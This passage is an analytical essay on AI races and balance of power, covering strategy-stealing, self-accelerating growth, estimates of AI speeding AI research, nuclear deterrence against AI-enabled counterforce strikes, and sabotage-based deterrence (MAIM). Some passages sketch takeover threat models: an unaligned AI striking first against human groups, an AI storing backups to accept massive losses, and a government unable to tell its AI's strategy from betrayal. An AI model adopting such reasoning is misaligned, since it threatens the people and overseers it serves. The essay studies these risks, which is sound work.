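Dai was not satisfied and compared the situation to a game of chess against a superhuman opponent. A human player may know that the opponent is taking up better positions and still be unable to stop this without handing every decision to a machine that cares only about winning. The user might also not realise that a resource is valuable, especially one that takes years to develop. The exchange ended without agreement.

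Christiano's answer is sound within its limits, but it requires a government to trust its AI a great deal. A government could tell its AI to preserve the government's freedom of action and let the AI decide how. It would then be supporting moves whose purpose it did not understand, and would struggle to tell a good strategy from a betrayal. A government that insisted on understanding every move before approving it would be safer from its own AI but weaker against a rival that did not insist.

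### When a strategy is open to both sides

Even when rivals' AI systems serve them, copying depends on several practical conditions. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains two of them with rival hedge funds. A fund with $1 million loses $100,000 to a competitor. It can split the remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that copy the competitor, and so expect to keep 90% of the money. This works only if the fund knows what the competitor is doing and is able to do the same.

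A side that fails to copy the other's strategy can quickly fall behind. In another of the essay's examples, two investors start with $50 each. One triples the money every year, and the other doubles it. After ten years the slower investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth, despite making a profit every year.

Hedge funds keep their methods secret, but a skilled rival can make up for some of what it doesn't know. A sufficiently good fund may need to know only that the aim is to make money. A less skilled fund needs more detail, though even one without any machine-learning engineers could run a competitor's trading model if it had the code and the data. Rivals of equal skill can therefore copy more from each other than unequal rivals can.

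Secrecy is more dangerous when one side does not know that it has an opponent. A small group planning a surprise attack would hide its existence as well as its methods. Taylor thinks a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it, but her theorem depends on the majority knowing the minority's policy.

Even a visible strategy may be impossible to copy in time. One critic gave the example of two gunmen with equally fast reactions. If one waits to see what the other does, he will be shot before he can copy the winning strategy, which is to shoot first. Defenders of the assumption reply that he didn't need to wait, because shooting first was open to both men from the start and a player who reasons well can work that out without seeing it done.

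This argument answers the objection only on average. If 99 human groups and one unaligned AI were equally powerful, each could destroy all the others with one surprise strike, and each was equally likely to strike first, there would be a 99% chance that the survivor was a human group. But each human group would have to be as willing as the AI to attack without warning, and 98 of them would die even if the other one survived. If the human groups preferred to wait, the AI would be more likely than any of them to strike first.

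When parity is only approximate, equal means are the condition most likely to fail. A large side can copy a small one by dividing into smaller groups, but a side with 49% of the resources cannot copy a strategy that needs 51%. Taylor proves that such strategies can be extremely powerful. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a randomly chosen number, each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it too. The 51 can therefore expect nearly the whole prize, even though the game is symmetric and the two sides are almost the same size.

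### Values that are costly to hold

A side also cannot copy the winning strategy if its values forbid it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this in a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive prolonged competition.

Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from arms races and other contests in which everyone loses. Two states in an arms race can stay level by copying each other, but they waste money doing so. Both may prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement would help them both. The problem is harder when one side's values make it weaker, because the stronger side then has no reason to agree to anything.

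A utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with happiness could behave exactly like a paperclip maker until the end, and only then use their resources differently. Carlsmith contrasts both with what he calls "locusts", actors that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even paperclips, would refuse to do this. An agreement to stop the burning would not appeal to locusts, because they value the burning itself.

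Burning a galaxy might not help. Some people who have discussed the idea think a small fraction of a galaxy's resources would be enough to send out probes at nearly the highest possible speed. If they are right, burning the rest would gain little.

Carlsmith also gives examples that do not depend on space travel. An actor that refuses to lie or kill may lose to one that does both. The most effective political system might involve exploitation or tyranny. Liberal democracies have done well for about a century, but he considers this too short a record to show that no crueller system could beat them. A side that stops to consider whether its strategy is wrong may also fall behind one that does not.

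Carlsmith admits that he gives his argument an unfair advantage by choosing the most threatening competitor from all possible value systems. A real rival may also have scruples that put it at a disadvantage. Two governments that want security and wealth, and answer to people who dislike mass murder, might be able to copy most of each other's strategies. The locust example shows only that equal skill and resources do not always let each rival copy the other's strategy.

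He proposes preventing such value systems from arising or becoming powerful. He finds this frightening because the necessary control could become tyrannical or halt progress, but he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control. Equally powerful rivals could impose such limits only by agreement, and the side with the most ruthless values would have the least reason to accept one.

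## How a lead in time can turn near-parity into dominance

Copying a strategy takes time, even for a rival with equal skill and no scruples about using it. The rival has to notice the new method, work out how it functions and build what it requires, while the leader keeps advancing. How far the rival falls behind during this delay depends on how fast both sides are improving and whether that pace is rising.

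### The same four months on two curves

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability four months after the leader. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower, because both grow at the same percentage rate.

A given lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when growth is faster. A four-month lead would make the leader about 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubled every month.

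The percentage rate of growth may also rise with capability. A simple formula for this is capability = 1/(T − t), where t is the current month and T is the month in which the formula reaches infinity. In the table, T is 12 for the leader and 16 for the follower, so the follower is still four months behind.

| Month | Leader's capability relative to follower's, doubling every 4 months | The same ratio, self-accelerating growth |
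|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 |
| 11.9 | 2 | 41 |

For the first eight months, the self-accelerating leader has a smaller lead than the exponential one. Then its ratio to its rival climbs from 5 to 41 in under four weeks. An inspector who compared the two sides in month 6 would correctly report that they were close, but the report would be badly out of date by the end of the year.

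Even a steady twofold lead could decide some contests. In the contest function described earlier, a side with twice the strength wins two-thirds of the time when m is 1, and about 99.9% of the time when m is 10.

Nothing real reaches infinity. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that even in a mathematical model, growth reaches it only under a demanding condition. An AI that helps to build its successor has to wait while people or machines design, train and test it. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If every round takes at least a week, say, only a limited number fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. For growth to reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would all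 fit within four years, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real rounds could keep shrinking like this.

Ord's result still allows the follower to fall further behind in capability, even if the generation time never changes. Suppose every round takes four months and squares the system's capability. The leader goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, with the follower one round behind. The leader is then 2, 4, 16 and finally 256 times as capable as the follower. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

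All these ratios depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly steady rate, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. "Twice as capable" therefore has no agreed meaning for AI in general. For a contest, it would be more useful to compare something like successful break-ins per week or working missiles per dollar.

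### Whether the first past the threshold wins

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the effect of a lead depends on how quickly AI rises from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the rise takes only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it takes years, several projects may be under way at once, and perhaps none will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

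An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses the term "monopolist interval" for the period in which only the winner of a race has the technology. This interval lasted four years for the atomic bomb. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans, the article puts it at "near infinity for the winner" and calls it fatal for the loser. It concludes that Washington and Beijing would each rather launch an unsafe system than come second.

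To keep its monopoly, however, the winner must stop everyone else from catching up. Suppose the leader in the table reaches a physical limit at month 11.9 and stops improving, while the follower continues along its own curve. The leader is 41 times as capable as the follower at that point, 20 times at month 14 and 10 times at month 15. By month 15.9 the two are level. So the leader has four months to do something the follower can't undo.

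*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. The new capability would also have to overcome their nuclear deterrents.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. To turn a better submarine design into a working submarine, shipyards need steel and crews need practice, and the first version of most weapons has faults that appear only in testing. Four months is very little time for any of this. Software is the main exception, because a program that breaks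 into networks can be used the day it is finished.

AI may also improve unevenly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics. A leader could then have superhuman AI programmers while its shipyards remained fairly ordinary. But the economists warn that small gaps in technical skill between AI developers could still become large gaps in power.

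### Outgrowing everyone else

A more patient leader could try to win without fighting. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, examines this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI systems and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to create more labour, which produces more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets bigger.

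Davidson uses the same kind of curve as in the table, except that T is now smaller for an economy that starts larger. If one country starts a third larger than another, the two follow the leader's and follower's curves exactly. A lead in size therefore works like a lead in time, and the larger economy eventually produces almost everything. This requires output to double every couple of years or faster. Davidson finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

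Trade makes this harder, because the United States produces only about a quarter of world output and other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point on its own, and the United States and its allies together are already past it.

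No country is self-sufficient either. Advanced chips depend on machines and skills spread across several countries. But if a break in trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. If its economy was doubling every few months, it would soon recover what it had lost.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. The leader has to make each discovery, and the others can copy it. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the announcement alone made such systems easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on its answers. Foreign engineers can take a robot apart to learn how to copy it. Much of the manufacturing would probably happen abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are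 outside any one country.

Davidson concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. That would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports, or if a small group seized power and wanted dominance more than prosperity.

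Theft might become harder in the later stages. A company whose research staff are all AI systems has few employees for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or recruit, and a leader with better AI should also have better defences against hacking. If so, diffusion would be weakest when the follower needed it most. This worry is reasonable, but nobody has yet run such a company, and the leader would still have to hide its products as well as its research.

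### Whether AI progress is already feeding on itself

A self-accelerating curve would need AI to speed up AI research, which is often called recursive self-improvement. People who say this has begun often mean different things. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, some mean any feedback from AI to its own development, while others mean only growth faster than exponential, or AI that improves itself without human help. It has clearly begun in the first sense.

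Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no staff or chips. They multiply three numbers: how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort, how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much AI capability grows as algorithms improve. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above one.

They estimate the first number at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, so each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

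They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' reports of working about four times as fast with the company's Claude models. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' speed was not clearly above zero, and 9% compounded 16 times is roughly a factor of four. At 15% per point, the engineers would have been more than nine times as fast.

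Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported working only 1.4 to 2 times as fast, which would be 2% to 4% per point. And writing code faster speeds up only part of research.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise, and the authors think the effect per point is growing. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Lines of code and compute show how much a company uses its AI, but they are weak evidence of how many discoveries the AI makes.

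In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. Rendall and colleagues write that we are "arguably" seeing early stages of the loop now. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, are more cautious in METR's note, but they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration stall, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

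Chips are one such bottleneck. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. If AI researchers have more ideas but no more chips to test them on, many ideas will have to wait. Good training data could also run short, and improvements may get harder to find once AI has made the easy ones.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements compound if the first effect is larger. In the paper's model, extra money and chips can make progress fast without any compounding, and compounding can begin while progress still looks ordinary, so a benchmark chart can't settle whether improvements are compounding.

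Burtsev's model also shows that an industry can be self-accelerating without having a runaway leader. When improvements pass easily between laboratories, the whole group can accelerate even though no laboratory could do so alone, but if laboratories keep their improvements to themselves, their capabilities gradually diverge. His parameters are illustrative, so the model can't show which of these is happening.

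### How close the rivals are

Public models have been close in capability for more than two years. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Leads are counted per model, so one can end when a company releases a better model of its own, without any rival catching up.

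Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag is longer in cyber skills, at six to seven months, according to an October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. If capability doubled every four months, a seven-month lead would make the leader about 3.4 times as capable as the follower, and a 14-month lead would make it about 11 times as capable.

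Lags of this kind measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched what a closed model had achieved 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model was well ahead of both, and we can't tell from the 3.4-month lag how long GLM's successors will need to reach it. If progress is accelerating and the follower can't copy, the next lag could be longer.

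An 8-point lead could also help the leading developer extend it. At 9% per point, compounded, the lead would make research about twice as productive. But if the developer releases its best model, rivals can use it too, within whatever limits the developer sets, so much of this advantage lasts only while the model stays private.

The index can't measure a model that outsiders have no access to, so a developer that kept its strongest system for its own research could be months further ahead than it appears from its products. Two developers with equal scores may also have enough chips to run very different numbers of copies for research. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much compute developers use to run AI for their own research, and found almost none.

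## Nuclear retaliation and the relative cost of attack and defence

A state may be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival even if its own AI is many times as capable as the rival's. To deter the leader, the weaker side needs enough weapons that would survive an attack to destroy some of the leader's cities, and the leader has to believe that it would use them. It can meet both conditions without matching the leader's technology or being able to win a war.

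A state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has what strategists call a *second-strike* capability. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave two examples of how this capability can help a weaker state resist a stronger one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. Yet the United States has not been able to dictate to Russia or North Korea on matters they consider vital.

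A *counterforce* strike is an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces, usually meant to destroy them before their owner can use them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for when such a strike would be worth attempting:

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

V is the smallest prize that would justify the strike, p is the chance that the strike disarms the opponent, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If the defender has ten submarines at sea, an attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each one has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even without I, the prize would then have to be worth two-thirds of the damage from retaliation. With a 99% chance against each submarine, the prize would still have to be worth about a tenth of that damage, which could mean a tenth of the attacker's major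 cities.

### Everything at once

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sets out what a disarming strike would require. The attacker must simultaneously find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, hit every silo, prevent the defender from launching first, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

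Submarines are the hardest targets to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to watch the oceans with large constellations of satellites. In some conditions, radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake. Laser sensors could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Because satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, underwater drones would have to follow each one.

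Winter-Levy doubts that this would work reliably. Most underwater drones have little endurance, and a defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain dependable for the next 20 years and beyond. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could have much of its own country destroyed.

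Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. AI could search satellite images much faster than human analysts and greatly reduce the area an attacker has to bomb, but the defender can build decoys. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale notes that both countries keep these trucks in garrisons during peacetime. The trucks would therefore be much easier to hit in a surprise attack than during a crisis, and only the submarines at sea would be hidden.

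Silos don't move, but a warhead has to land almost on top of one to destroy it, and by then the missile inside may have been launched. Many nuclear states have a policy of *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors detect an attack, before the first explosion. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a reply, but that missiles launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten.

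The attacker could try to kill the leaders or cut their communications. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if the national leadership appeared to be gone.

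Missile defence could make up for an imperfect strike, but present systems are small. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would use up all 44 on 11 warheads, with about a 96% chance of stopping each one if the shots were independent. Missile defence also does nothing against a bomb smuggled into a port, or against Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing.

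Pimpale thinks accurate missiles with very small warheads could weaken the taboo by reducing expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He considers that death toll well within the range of wars nations are willing to start.

Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real targets. In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to be certain where all of China's weapons were. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that fly part of an orbit before coming down, calls it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that destroys a large fraction of American nuclear forces.

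Strategists disagree about whether an attacker would need to destroy its opponent's entire nuclear arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90% would achieve little. American policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes this view might find an AI lead useful in a crisis long before it could fully disarm an opponent.

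### The price of one more missile

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive to attempt on the necessary scale. His main tool is the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what one side must spend to cancel one dollar of the other side's weapons. Suppose a missile costs the retaliator $1 million and an interceptor costs the attacker $10 million. Each dollar the retaliator spends on missiles forces the attacker to spend ten, so the retaliator can always afford to restore its deterrent. If an AI lead cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the attacker needs to spend only ten cents to cancel each dollar the retaliator spends.

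In this example, only one side gets cheaper weapons. The last two rows of the table extend Pimpale's figures to the case where both sides do, which he does not calculate himself.

| Whose costs fall | Retaliator's missile | Attacker's interceptor | Attacker's cost to cancel $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | $1 million | $10 million | $10 |
| Attacker's only, a hundredfold | $1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
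| Attacker's only, tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Both sides', tenfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 |

If both sides' costs fall tenfold, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. So if both sides have equally good AI, the retaliator remains as well protected as before, however good that AI becomes, as long as AI makes missiles and interceptors cheaper at the same rate.

The table also shows a gap in Pimpale's argument. His ten-cent ratio requires the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, but he expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, making defence as expensive as attack.

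Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration, which are mostly desk work, account for about 50–70% of their spending. If AI did all of that for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require building and launching their products for between a fifth and a third of the present cost. That is conceivable, since some of this spending is also desk work and some components are overpriced. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A hundredfold reduction would require building and launching for 2% or 3% of the present cost, and his accounting evidence doesn't support a reduction that large.

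A rich attacker might accept having to spend far more on defence than its opponent spends on retaliation. The United States, whose economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, could in principle spend ten dollars for every Russian dollar, although it has never come close to buying a full defence. An attacker whose economy is only as large as its opponent's can't do this, so a ratio of 10 to 1 favours the side that wants to retaliate.

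Space-based interceptors also have the disadvantage that they circle the Earth, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The system in Pimpale's study would have about 100,000. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one place, that system could stop about 60. It might stop a few missiles that survived a successful first strike, but a large surviving force could overwhelm it.

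### What a large lead would change

Pimpale estimates that a country could be ready to disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the ability to launch a second strike will probably survive. They disagree with Pimpale mainly about how quickly a weaker state can respond. Winter-Levy points out that a defender can use decoys, road netting and faster trucks without having AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale replies that the leader's AI will find counters to these measures faster than the defender can invent new ones.

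New submarines would certainly arrive too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Much therefore depends on how long simple countermeasures can keep an attacker uncertain. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could create a dangerous period before the defender adapts. A partial precedent is the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than people commonly acknowledge, though never well enough to attempt a disarming strike.

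*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* differs from Pimpale on whether a leader could ever be confident enough to attack. It argues that some weapons would probably survive an attack, but that the weaker state would still lose eventually. In this view, a deterrent only gives that state time, which is useful only if it can develop its own AI. China could probably use the time to protect its forces. Russia, which can hardly compete in AI, would be left with working missiles and an obsolete economy. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to overwhelm or to coerce without force.

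The essay and Winter-Levy disagree about whether economic superiority eventually brings political control. The essay cites the Soviet Union, which collapsed with its arsenal intact after an expensive arms race, while Winter-Levy cites North Korea, which has kept its independence despite a far greater economic disadvantage. Neither case settles the question, but North Korea is the closer analogy because its opponents have tried to coerce it for decades and failed.

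Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib consider both outcomes in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) and don't predict which will occur. If deterrence survives, they write, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. It could still win many wars in other countries, because nuclear weapons deter attacks only on interests a state would risk destruction to protect. American nuclear weapons, for example, did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. If the United States lost the race, it could probably still defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

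Goldstein and Salib think a country that has kept its homeland safe but lost its influence abroad could remain in that position, while the essay would regard it as already on the way to defeat. They also put more weight than Pimpale on the simplicity of nuclear weapons, which are not networked and can't be hacked directly. Pimpale's attacker would only need to find the weapons and hit them. Goldstein and Salib differ from Winter-Levy and Lalwani on how far present technology can guide a forecast. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reason mostly from improvements to known sensors and weapons, and conclude that deterrence will probably hold. Goldstein and Salib leave open whether it will, though they warn against assuming that AI can do anything.

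All four positions assume that the attacker has something to lose. A reader of the online essay objected that an AI could store backups of itself and accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The author agreed that such an actor would be willing to strike with a much smaller lead. In the formula above, D would be close to zero, so almost any prize would justify an attack. Two AI systems of equal strength might then fail to deter each other even if both had a perfectly secure second strike. Leaders who no longer need their citizens as workers or soldiers could become harder to deter for a similar reason.

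### When both sides invest more

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine how this balance changes when attacker and defender both increase their effort by the same proportion. They find that such increases often help the attacker at first and the defender later.

In their example, an army tries to break through a defended border with ten crossing points, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from either side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly. The attacker packs as many soldiers as it can into a few points and loses two for every defender there.

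| Soldiers on each side | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 0 |

When each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends all of its soldiers to a point with only 100 defenders. When each side has 5,000, the invasion fails because the defender can place 500 soldiers at every point along the border, enough to stop the largest force that fits there.

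Adding interceptors doesn't close the gaps in a missile defence the way adding soldiers closes the gaps along a border. In a simple model that Garfinkel and Dafoe use for attacks on a warship, some missiles always get past. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of success and the two sides fire equal numbers, 10 missiles produce 4.5 hits on average, and 1,000 produce 450. If the same model is applied to nuclear forces, an equal build-up would strengthen retaliation, and a shield that let through 45% of a thousand warheads would be nearly useless.

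Cyber defence looks more like defending a border. Suppose a piece of software has 100 hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, the defender will on average have repaired one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine to exploit. If each finds 50, the attacker can exploit about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, and if each finds all 100, none are left. AI that improves both sides' searches could therefore make networks less safe for a time and then much safer. If the two sides use similar AI, they may also find more of the same flaws, which helps the defender throughout.

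This result depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find and on nobody adding new ones in the meantime. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains. An old hospital network, for example, could become easier to break into while a government's best systems become more secure.

Nobody knows where on this curve real networks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that work on AI defences can also speed up attacks, and that the effect on the balance between the two is sometimes unpredictable. In the 2026 interview, Winter-Levy says it is an open question whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace. He expects nuclear command networks to be among the best protected, and adds that an intruder could not safely test an attack on them, because the test might look like the start of a war. Pimpale also thinks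 attackers are unlikely to hack warning systems outright. He is more worried that flaws found by AI could let an attacker confuse or delay these systems, and a delay of a few minutes could be enough if the missiles arrive in ten minutes.

### Fear of a strike that nobody can yet make

A state can react before it has proof that its rival can disarm it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as disarming strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power must assume a growing risk of losing its weapons. Pimpale expects that, before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors, major powers will add weapons, rely more on launch on warning and allow themselves less time to decide. They might also try to sabotage the leading state's AI industry.

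The leader may find it difficult to reassure other countries. They would notice thousands of new satellites, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice if American AI became much better at analysing data that the United States already collects. They could miss a real breakthrough, or fear one that had not happened.

Some measures that protect a deterrent also make accidents more likely. A government that fears an attack will kill its leaders can let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more countries might build dead-hand systems, perhaps designed to fire unless they receive a coded message at regular intervals. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They grant that AI could make some decisions more rational, but cite Kenneth Payne's argument that a machine programmed on the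 assumption that opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for a missile. As the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Detecting a launch and initially assessing whether it threatens North America would take the first four or five minutes under the American procedures described in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*. If the missile came from a submarine near the coast, about half the warning time would be gone before the president heard of it.

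Several nuclear states have promised that humans will keep control of launch decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed what this means in practice and have no way to hold each other to it.

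## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent could attack its rival's AI projects before the rival builds the satellites and interceptors those projects would make possible. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed turning this danger into a system of deterrence, which they called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage the attempt.

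They meant this both as a forecast of how rivals would behave and as advice on making the resulting standoff more stable.

### The case for sabotage

States have a reason to stop a rival that is about to build a superintelligence, even if they can't tell whether the rival will keep control of it. The rival may be able to use the system to invent weapons faster than anyone else can respond to them, or it may lose control of the system and endanger every country, including its own allies.

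A promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, write that Russia would not be reassured by such a promise from the United States. Delaney suggests that American developers could build their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would accept that restriction.

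The responses escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival and might then secretly degrade a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres, first through computer networks and later with missiles. The most extreme step would be to attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. The rival could back down at any step.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are currently easy to attack. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

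The proposal also includes measures to keep the threats from causing a war. States would discuss which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability to attack in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences. Eventually, states would also inspect each other's facilities.

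### Preventing a capability or punishing its use

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that seems likely to bring dominance |
| What the response does | Destroys much of the attacker's country | Disables the project |
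| How a state knows when to respond | Sensors detect a launch | Analysts infer what a project can do |
| What happens if half the response fails | The attacker still loses cities | The project may continue |

Under nuclear deterrence, both sides can own the weapons but face punishment for using them, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop a state from acquiring the capability at all. Hendrycks and Khoja say American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel to MAIM.

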